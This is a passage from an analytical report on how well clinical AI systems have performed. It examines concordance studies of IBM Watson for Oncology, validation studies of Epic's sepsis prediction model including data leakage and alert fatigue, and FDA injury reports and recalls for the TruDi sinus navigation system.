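| | Agreement on "recommended" only | Agreement including "for consideration" |
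|---|---|---|
| India, 638 breast cancers | 46% | 73% at first, 93% after the second look |
| South Korea, 69 colorectal cancers | 46% | 87% |
| Pooled studies | 53% of 2,463 cases | 82% of 1,807 cases |

In 166 of the 1,738 cases with fuller data, or almost one in ten, the doctors chose a treatment that the program had marked in red.

The Korean doctors followed the American guidelines in 97% of their choices, but those guidelines often allow several treatments, and the program ranked them differently than the doctors did. It tended to place older drug combinations above newer ones, and it did not recommend the drug oxaliplatin for patients over 70 because of the risk of nerve damage. Some patients with advanced rectal cancer received a cheaper treatment than the program's choice because the national insurance did not cover the expensive one.

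Doctors at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with the program in about 33% of cases, according to an unpublished study, and the hospital dropped it. Leif Jensen, who directed the centre that included the hospital's oncology department, complained that the program gave too much weight to American studies. IBM overreached by selling it abroad without first testing it against local drugs, budgets and guidelines, although the company said hospitals could customize it. The manager of the program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok replied that his doctors saw little point in teaching Watson their treatments so that it could repeat them.

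### Why agreement does not show benefit

The Bangkok doctors' complaint also applies to concordance studies. If the program's recommendations always match the doctor's, every patient gets the same treatment as before. The program can improve care only when its recommendation differs from the doctor's, is right, and leads the doctor to change the plan. A concordance study counts every difference as a failure, including any where the program was right.

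Suwanvecho and colleagues, who included IBM staff, dealt with part of this problem at Bumrungrad. They paired the program's green options with the treatments that patients had actually received, hid which was which, and asked a panel of the hospital's oncologists to judge them. Of 313 pairs, the panel found:

| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both treatments acceptable, or identical | 219 |
| Only the program's option unacceptable | 47 |
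| Only the doctors' treatment unacceptable | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The program's option was unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctors' treatment in 47 (15%). The difference was largest in lung cancer, where 24 of the program's options and 9 of the doctors' treatments were unacceptable out of 88 pairs. In breast cancer the numbers were nearly equal, at 36 and 33 out of 126. The program might have helped in the 19 pairs where only the doctors' treatment was unacceptable, if the doctors could have distinguished these from the 47 where only the program's option was unacceptable.

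One of those 47 was a patient with advanced lung cancer. The panel rejected the program's option partly because it included bevacizumab, which carries a risk of bleeding.

This is a better test than counting agreement, but it still measures opinion. "Acceptable" meant in line with Bumrungrad's own practice, which favoured its doctors. The researchers left out cases where the program's options were unavailable in Thailand, which favoured the program. The panel did not review the 166 identical pairs, so it would have missed any mistake that the program and the doctors shared.

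Watson might have done the most good in hospitals without cancer specialists. UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia's capital had no oncologists, and its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to the manager of Bumrungrad's Watson program, whose company owned most of the hospital. Advice modelled on MSK's specialists may well be better than a generalist's guess. But when MSK defended the product's safety, it relied on the treating physician to catch bad advice, and a generalist is less likely to notice a wrong chemotherapy recommendation. No study measured whether the Mongolian patients did better.

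### The MD Anderson project

IBM's other early cancer project never reached patients. In June 2012, the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build the Oncology Expert Advisor, which used Watson technology but was separate from the product that MSK trained. It was supposed to read patients' records and the medical literature and help doctors elsewhere match MD Anderson's standard of care.

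The project began with one group of blood cancers, then expanded to other leukaemias and lung cancer. The university extended IBM's contract 12 times. MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions* (2017) reports that IBM received $39 million for work originally contracted at $2.4 million. The consulting firm PwC received more than $21 million. The total came to $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017).

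According to the technology magazine CIO, an audit the university published in January 2017 found that almost all the spending lacked the board's approval and that contractors were paid whether or not they finished the work in their original contracts. MD Anderson changed its medical records software in 2016, and nobody adapted the advisor to the new system. IBM ended its support that September, and agreed with the university that the advisor was not ready for clinical use and should not be used to treat patients.

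The auditors examined contracts and purchasing and said they were giving no opinion on the science, so their report is good evidence of wasted money but not of bad medical advice. IBM called the pilot a success. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, Lynda Chin, who had led the project until 2015, said that it had worked technically and that the contractors had delivered what they owed, though not exactly as written 18 months earlier. She considered it a research experiment that the university should not have judged as an IT purchase.

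Chin told STAT that teaching a computer to read medical records, with their abbreviations, shorthand and errors, had been much harder than anyone expected. The larger obstacle was a shortage of data on how patients had fared. She thought even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which subgroups responded to which drugs, and Watson had no network of hospitals to supply more data. The MSK product did not need this data because it learned from specialists' opinions, but for the same reason it could not improve on those opinions.

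In 2022 IBM gave up its health business, which became a separate company called Merative under the private equity firm Francisco Partners.

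## The Epic Sepsis Model

IBM struggled to get hospital records into Watson, but Epic Systems, a Wisconsin software company, already ran the record systems. In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used its software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic could therefore offer them a prediction tool that read every chart automatically, and its model became one of the most widely used for sepsis.

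Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids, which work better when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% rise in mortality. But the first symptoms are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor at the University of Michigan, says it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care. An alarm that went off before staff recognized sepsis could save lives.

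### How version 1 worked

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a *penalized logistic regression* that used fixed weights to turn facts from the record, such as age, test results and medicines, into a score from 0 to 100. When Epic calculated the weights, the penalty discouraged large ones, which keeps an equation from following chance patterns in old data too closely.

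The software repeated the calculation every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a patient's stay. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8. The reporter Amy Carpenter Aquino describes a hospital that used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. A pop-up message prompted the clinician to open a set of sepsis orders if the symptoms fitted. The clinician could also answer that they did not fit, or that the patient was already getting treatment.

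### What the alerts caught and missed

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had tested it adequately outside Epic. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's hospitals. The hospitals had licensed the model, which Epic told customers was highly accurate, but Singh knew of no independent test. In 2021, he, Andrew Wong and other colleagues published one, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

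They used 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019, and counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the septic patients. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
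| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

- Sensitivity: 843 / 2,552 = 33%
- Specificity: 29,775 / 35,903 = 83%
- PPV: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

Sepsis was more common among patients with an alert (12%) than among those without one (5%). But the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and seven of every eight alerts were false.

Many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged did not need the alert, because staff gave 660 of them antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Clinicians had not treated the other 183 promptly. These patients could have gained most from an alert, though some alerts may have come too late to change anything.

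Septic patients whom the model flagged and clinicians were late to treat made up 7% of all the septic patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* wrongly gives the figure as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, which makes the model look worse than it was. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients without an alert got timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. Clinicians were therefore late with roughly 870 patients, and the model flagged about one in five of them. Staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged patients to reach each of these.

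Even that assumes one alert per patient. The score can cross the cut-off many times in a stay, and staff who rechecked the patient each time would have made 109 checks for every case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

### Epic's reply

Epic's own tests at three sites had found an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Singh's team found 0.63. Epic disputed the conclusions and told *Wired* that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. It also objected that Michigan had set a low cut-off, which would probably produce more false alarms.

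This objection is weak. Michigan's cut-off of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more septic patients than the 67% it already missed. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the cut-off.

Higher cut-offs also delay the alerts. In research reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the higher, more accurate cut-offs. With cut-offs of 8 to 10, the model could have identified only 13% to 20% of patients usefully ahead of the staff. When a study criticized the alerts as late, Epic said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that the researchers had used cut-offs several points higher than most of its customers did, the reverse of its answer to Michigan. Both answers describe the trade-off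 correctly, but a better model would have made it less severe.

The difference in definitions explains more of the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh said that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. But a hospital buying an early warning system would reasonably expect it to find patients whose sepsis its doctors had not yet recognized.

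### How a doctor's suspicion leaks into the score

Version 1 used treatments, including antibiotics, among its inputs. Patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis, so this improves the prediction on paper. It also lets the model copy the doctor. Researchers call the problem *leakage*, because information about the answer gets into the data used to predict it. An invented case shows how it works:

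1. At 2:00 a patient develops a fever. The score is 4.
2. At 2:10 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics.
3. At 2:15 the software reads the orders. The score rises to 9 and an alert appears.
4. At 3:00 the patient's blood pressure falls, and the case now meets the formal definition of sepsis.

If a researcher compares the time of the alert with the time the patient met the formal definition of sepsis, the model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, even though the doctor was five minutes ahead of the alert.

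Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came after that point. They used 77,582 Michigan stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis. As signs that staff suspected sepsis, they took orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are in trouble. In 85% of the septic stays, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then repeated the test with fewer and fewer of the scores:

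| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, even after sepsis began | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before staff acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than guessing. The PPV of 5% is almost the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who would develop sepsis.

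Leakage may not account for the whole drop. Scores from earlier in a stay use fewer test results, which would make any model less accurate. Doctors also order lactate tests for other reasons, and lactate was the first sign in 47% of the septic stays. If some of those orders were routine, the researchers cut off the scores before anyone suspected sepsis, which made their evaluation too strict. Still, excluding scores after a blood culture order alone lowered the AUROC to 0.53. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said her team suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally".

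The alerts also came late in Houston. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in 2023 for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis in only 15% of the cases they counted for that period. Half of the alerts for septic patients appeared after sepsis had begun, and the median warning was zero minutes. Doctors saw these alerts, and the definition of sepsis required a blood culture and antibiotics, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a case. This would tend to make the model look better than it was.

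### Different hospitals, different accuracy

The results in Michigan and Houston were not unusual. Researchers tested version 1 in nine hospitals, on more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022, and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. It was least accurate in the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays, where the AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56. This may be because very ill patients have abnormal test results whether or not they have sepsis.

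*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.65, with a margin of error from 0.61 to 0.70. That entire range is below Epic's.

The pooled figure covers 922,754 hospital stays but comes from only three studies. The dates of the second Michigan study include all those of the first, so the total almost certainly counts many stays twice. The hospitals also differed so much that 0.65 is a poor guide to what any one of them should expect. There is good evidence that version 1 fell short of Epic's figures in most places, but weaker evidence of how far short it fell.

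### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency of staff to dismiss alerts after seeing too many false or useless ones. It can make a model perform worse in use than in testing, because a correct alert doesn't help if a nurse closes it unread. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to both workload and the model's errors.

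The number of alerts can also change without a change to the software. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 hospitals in four health systems when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling planned operations. Epic had built the model from records with no COVID patients.

Epic defends its model as less noisy than the older alternatives. Many hospitals screen for sepsis with the SIRS criteria, a checklist of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its own analysis found the model caught more septic patients than checklists like SIRS while flagging 27% fewer patients. A Colorado health system also got 19% fewer alerts with the model than with another simple score. Epic told Becker's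 that the study of late alerts had found its model the most accurate of the scores compared. So version 1 may have improved on a checklist in some hospitals, even though it fell well short of what Epic advertised.

### Version 2

Epic began work on version 2 of the model in February 2021, before Singh's team published, and released it in 2022. The new version is a *gradient-boosted tree ensemble*, a machine learning model that adds up the answers of a series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, so they no longer all have to use the same weights. Epic trained it on a newer clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

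Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Singh was among the researchers, as was Yasir Tarabichi, who had published more favourable research on version 1. Each health system had retrained the model locally. To compare them fairly, the team set the cut-off in each place so that the model caught 60% of the septic patients:

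| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second row shows results from the kind of test that version 1 had failed at Michigan. Version 2 lost hardly any accuracy when the researchers excluded scores from after the staff acted, and its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the staff acted. It did better at every site than version 1, which kept running unseen on the same patients and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 7% to 14%.

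False alarms remain common. Between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, mostly because the base rate was low (1.8% in the MetroHealth analysis). Staff who responded to every score above the cut-off would make between 24 and 69 checks to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours. Based on the cut-offs, a score of 30 also means different things in different places, so each hospital has reason to run its own test before switching the alerts on.

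The study excluded patients who became septic in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% of the septic encounters at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

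### Which sepsis?

Sepsis has no single test, and the model's accuracy depends on which definition researchers use. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in a Massachusetts health system in 2024 and checked the same scores against three definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Septic encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
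| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC's national statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A seller could quote a score of 0.94 and a critic 0.85 for the same model on the same patients. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, at the cut-off that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Two of these definitions, Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, also require that a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose infections nobody suspected therefore don't count as cases, so testing the model against either definition cannot show whether it would have found them. Singh had made much the same complaint about Epic's definition for version 1.

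The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Few of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits, which probably helps explain why even version 1 reached 0.84 at one of their sites.

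Dutta's team also checked for leakage. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they used only scores from before the orders for blood cultures and antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate order, but a second measure of accuracy rose, so the result is hard to interpret.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, are more sceptical of version 2. They tested it without local retraining on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts system, near Boston. When they judged it in the usual way, by each patient's highest score, it had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for each true one. But staff see scores as they arrive and do not know which will be the highest. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC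 fell to 0.62 and false alerts rose to 24 for each true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the alert burden. In Tuttle's data, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The other two studies also judged individual scores and got much better results, from 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four or eight hours. They used locally trained versions and different counting methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from local training.

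### What happened to patients

The best evidence on treatment comes from Tarabichi's randomized trial of version 1 at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarizes the results for 598 emergency patients with sepsis. With the warning switched on, the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 days to 24.1.

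This result may be consistent with the finding that the alerts gave doctors little new information, because the MetroHealth system also notified a pharmacist automatically. In ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi said that the pharmacists appreciated it most. Even after a doctor suspects sepsis, the drug may take a long time to reach the patient, and an alert at that point could shorten the wait. The trial therefore supports the combined system of alerts and pharmacist notifications in one emergency department, but it doesn't show that the score predicts sepsis early.

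In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Epic cites this result and a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis. The 44% figure comes from a before-and-after study at a single centre, whose researchers described it as a reason for more rigorous work. Among patients with a score of at least 5 who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, deaths fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital adopted the model. Any other improvement in sepsis care during those years would also have contributed to the fall.

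A 2026 study, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, tried to deal with this problem. It used 86,884 encounters from before clinicians could see the scores to predict what would have happened without them in 14,254 later encounters. The expected in-hospital death rate for the later patients was 1.82%, and the actual rate was 1.21%. Antibiotic use was 43.5% instead of the expected 47.0%, so the alerts do not seem to have caused a surge in needless prescriptions. The study also found no sign of additional harm from delayed treatment.

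The drop in deaths is suspiciously large. It equals a third of all expected hospital deaths, and only about a third of hospital deaths involve sepsis. To cause the whole drop, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death from sepsis or save many patients who were deteriorating for other reasons. The share of patients with sepsis also fell when the scores became visible. The later period ran only from August to December 2024, and there was no comparison hospital. Healthier patients or other changes in care may well explain part of the improvement.

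None of these studies traces an injury or death to either version of the model. The model could have harmed patients if staff were reassured by the absence of an alert, or if false alerts led to unnecessary tests and drugs or drew attention away from sicker patients. Such harm would be hard to find in the records, because a patient the model missed looks like any other patient with a late diagnosis. The Michigan studies of version 1 measured accuracy and timing, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess how alert timing affected patients in Houston.

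## Injury reports from AI-guided sinus surgery

No study has traced an injury to the Epic model. At least ten people reportedly suffered injuries in operations that used TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, but nobody has established whether the software contributed to them.

Sinus surgeons work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. TruDi shows the position of the surgeon's instrument on a scan of the patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, launched it in 2018 and added machine learning in September 2021. Integra LifeSciences bought Acclarent, including TruDi, in 2024.

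### How TruDi locates an instrument

Two FDA summaries that Innolitics reproduces, together with ENTtoday's *Here are some new advances in sinus navigation systems* (2022), which covers products of this kind, describe the process:

1. Before the operation, staff load a CT or MR scan of the patient's head.
2. The surgeon traces the patient's face with a tracked probe, and the software lines up the traced contours with the same contours on the scan. This step is called *registration*.
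3. A pad gives off a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument. The software calculates the tip's position from that current.
4. A tracker fixed to the forehead lets the software correct for movements of the head.
5. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

An error at any step can put the icon in the wrong place. If registration is off by 3 mm, the icon will be off too, however well the magnetic tracking works. TruDi's specification allows a typical error of 2 mm, so a single reading can be off by more. In simulated operations, the typical error was a little over 1 mm.

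### What the machine learning added

Acclarent (2021) announced two new features. TruSeg automatically outlines and labels structures on the CT scan, such as the eyes and brain, so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument gets near one. TruPath calculates the shortest route to a target that doesn't cross bone. Acclarent's president, Jeff Hopkins, called the software "a leap forward". In the same announcement, Acclarent warned that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system.

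Most of the injury reports involve a wrong instrument position. As Acclarent describes the two features, neither calculates the position, which comes from the magnetic tracking that TruDi already had.

Machine learning could still have contributed. If TruSeg outlined a structure in the wrong place, the alert might come too late or not at all, and a surgeon used to getting alerts might take the lack of one as a sign of safety. The update that added the new features could also have introduced a fault in the ordinary code around them, which could injure patients without any failure of the AI.

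### What Reuters counted

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) compared reports the FDA received about TruDi before and after the change.

| | Before AI, about three years | After AI, from late 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of malfunctions and injuries | 8 | At least 100 |
| People reportedly injured | 1 | At least 10, by November 2025 |

Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. Most of the later injuries allegedly happened after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for instruments inside patients' heads. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, leaked from one patient's nose. A surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

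Integra replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation in which something went wrong. It added that no credible evidence linked TruDi or its AI to any of the alleged injuries.

The first part of the reply fairly describes what such reports can establish. The second part is harder to assess, because the evidence that might show a link, including the operation records, is mostly not public.

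### Why the reports cannot give a rate

The reports come from the FDA's MAUDE database. A manufacturer must file one when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report some incidents, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports are unverified and often incomplete, and several can describe the same incident. The FDA removes trade secrets before publishing them.

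Nobody has published the number of TruDi operations either, so Reuters' count can't show whether the rate of reports rose. Suppose surgeons had used the system 10,000 times before the change. The 8 reports from that period would then be a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 operations. The 100 reports since would be the same rate if surgeons had used it another 125,000 times, but about six times that rate, or 5 per 1,000, if they had used it another 20,000 times.

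Use of TruDi probably grew, since it was new in 2018 and Acclarent was promoting it as the first product of its kind with AI. But use would have had to grow about ninefold to account for the whole rise in yearly reports.

The count also depends on how much attention the device gets. In September 2023 Acclarent wrote to hospitals about a fault and asked them to report any problems with the affected equipment. A lawsuit can also alert a manufacturer to an injury that it must then report. Morgan & Morgan's *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*, an advertisement that the law firm reviewed in May 2026, invites TruDi patients to seek compensation. The advertisement is too recent to have affected the Reuters count but could well raise later ones. Underreporting lowers the count, because a surgeon who blames a complication on bad luck has little reason to tell the FDA.

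One of the eight early reports involved an injury, as did about one in ten of the later ones. The reports so became much more frequent but not noticeably more serious, although one early injury is far too few for a firm comparison.

### Two strokes and a disputed 80% target

The two stroke patients each sued in Texas, and their lawsuits give more detail about cases already in the count. Both had a sinuplasty, in which a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, performed both.

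Erin Ralph had her sinus surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, that a carotid artery was injured, and that the resulting clot caused her stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawyer argues in a court filing that Dean's own records show he did not realize the artery was close. If so, the screen may have shown the wrong position, or Dean may have misread a correct one. A court order keeps the records sealed.

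Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation in May 2023. Her lawsuit alleges that Hopkins wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", and that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems. It also claims that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and the material supporting Fernihough's claims is also sealed.

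The 80% figure may describe how closely the software's outlines of anatomy overlap with an expert's, which would be much less alarming than being wrong one time in five. Developers often test this kind of software by measuring that overlap. One common score divides the area that the two outlines share by the total area they cover. For a round structure 5 mm across, an outline of the right size that sits about 0.4 mm to one side would score 80%. According to Innolitics (2023), the FDA cleared a program for outlining the spine that scored above 80% on this measure, and another product, from Ceevra, scored from 0.81 to 0.90 on a related measure.

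Acclarent's target was ordinary for this kind of software if it was an overlap score, but a poor standard for use beside the brain if it meant labelling four out of five structures correctly. Even software with a good average overlap could make a dangerous mistake in one patient.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA's summary of version 2 partly supports the distribution claim by listing Biosense Webster (Israel), another Johnson & Johnson company, as the physical manufacturer. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the ongoing cases.

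In an earlier dispute, the Texas Court of Appeals ordered a trial court to deny a petition by Ralph (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The judgment favored Acclarent but does not address whether TruDi caused her stroke. Both lawsuits were continuing in February 2026, and no ruling on the cause of either injury appears to have been published since.

### Recalls for wrong positions

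The recall records provide better evidence than the injury reports do that TruDi could show an instrument in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette, a scraping instrument with a bendable shaft and a sensor in its tip. Version 2.3.1 of the software displayed the tip in the wrong position. Possible consequences included leaks of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2.

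The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change". This supports the view that a software update made TruDi less safe, at least for a time and with one instrument. But the record does not mention machine learning or any injuries. The fault probably does not explain the two strokes, because the lawsuits concern balloon operations.

Other recalls had causes unrelated to AI. Before the 2021 launch, Acclarent recalled three lots of suction instruments because calibration faults made the system display the tip's orientation incorrectly, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Acclarent, Inc. recalls TruDi NAV Suction*. In October 2025 Integra began a recall because certain combinations of an adapter and the forehead tracker could make the system less accurate than specified. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) lists the recall as ongoing, and RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing*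 (2025) lists 1,198 units. TruDi could therefore show a wrong position even with its AI features switched off.

### Separating the software from the surgeon

For a single injury, investigators would need the patient's scan, the log of positions that TruDi displayed, the labels and alerts it produced, and any video from inside the nose. A scan taken afterwards could show where the damage was. They could then compare the possible causes:

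| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Tracking or registration error | The displayed position differs from where the instrument really was |
| Machine-learning error | The position is right, but a label or suggested route is wrong |
| Surgeon's error | The position, labels and route are right, but the instrument went too far |

More than one row could apply to the same operation. Air crash investigators routinely get this kind of evidence from flight recorders, but most of what is known about TruDi comes from short reports and lawyers' claims.

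Researchers would need to know how many operations used each software version, whether the AI features were on, and how difficult each case was to learn whether the features raised the risk overall. Comparing the same surgeons before and after the update would remove differences in skill, but not changes in the patients they treated. Randomly assigning the features to be on or off in each operation would be more reliable, but serious injuries are rare, so a trial would have to be large. If these injuries occurred in 1 of every 1,000 operations without the features and 2 of every 1,000 with them, the trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

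A cheaper test would be to run stored scans through TruSeg and have surgeons check its labels. This could reveal dangerous mistakes without putting a patient at risk, but it would not show how surgeons respond to them.

### Clearance without a trial

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs but not for most AI devices. Their makers usually use a process called 510(k), showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, even if the older device contains no AI.

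TruDi's version 2 gained clearance this way in January 2020, by comparison with an earlier Acclarent system and one made by Fiagon. The evidence came from laboratory tests, simulated operations and work on cadavers. In simulated use, version 2 had an average error of 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for the earlier Acclarent system and 1.79 mm for Fiagon's. The FDA accepted version 2 as equivalent.

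The 2023 recall record lists the faulty software under this 2020 clearance, which predates the AI launch, so Acclarent may have added the AI features without obtaining a new clearance. US rules allow this when a change could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer initially decides whether a change meets that standard.

In July 2023, 28 days after receiving the application, the FDA cleared version 3 based on a comparison with version 2. Its additions included manual editing of the outlined anatomy and a 3D view of the path to a target, which seem to build on TruSeg and TruPath. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, clinical data "was not necessary". The listed tests covered tracking accuracy and whether the software worked as designed, but not whether surgeons using it injured fewer patients.

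A practical argument for this route is that requiring a trial before every update would have delayed the correction for the curette, leaving hospitals with faulty software for longer. This argument is weaker when an update gives the surgeon a new kind of advice. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach is not up to the task of ensuring that AI devices are safe and effective.

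### Recalls of other AI devices

Reuters also describes a study of recalls that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. They linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, roughly twice the figure for all devices authorized under similar rules. Better testing might have caught faults that appeared so soon.

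The study does not show that AI caused the faults or that the faults injured anyone. A recall can be a correction rather than a withdrawal, as with the TruDi curette, which Acclarent told customers not to return. Software makers may also find and correct faults sooner than makers of purely mechanical devices, so their recalls would come earlier.

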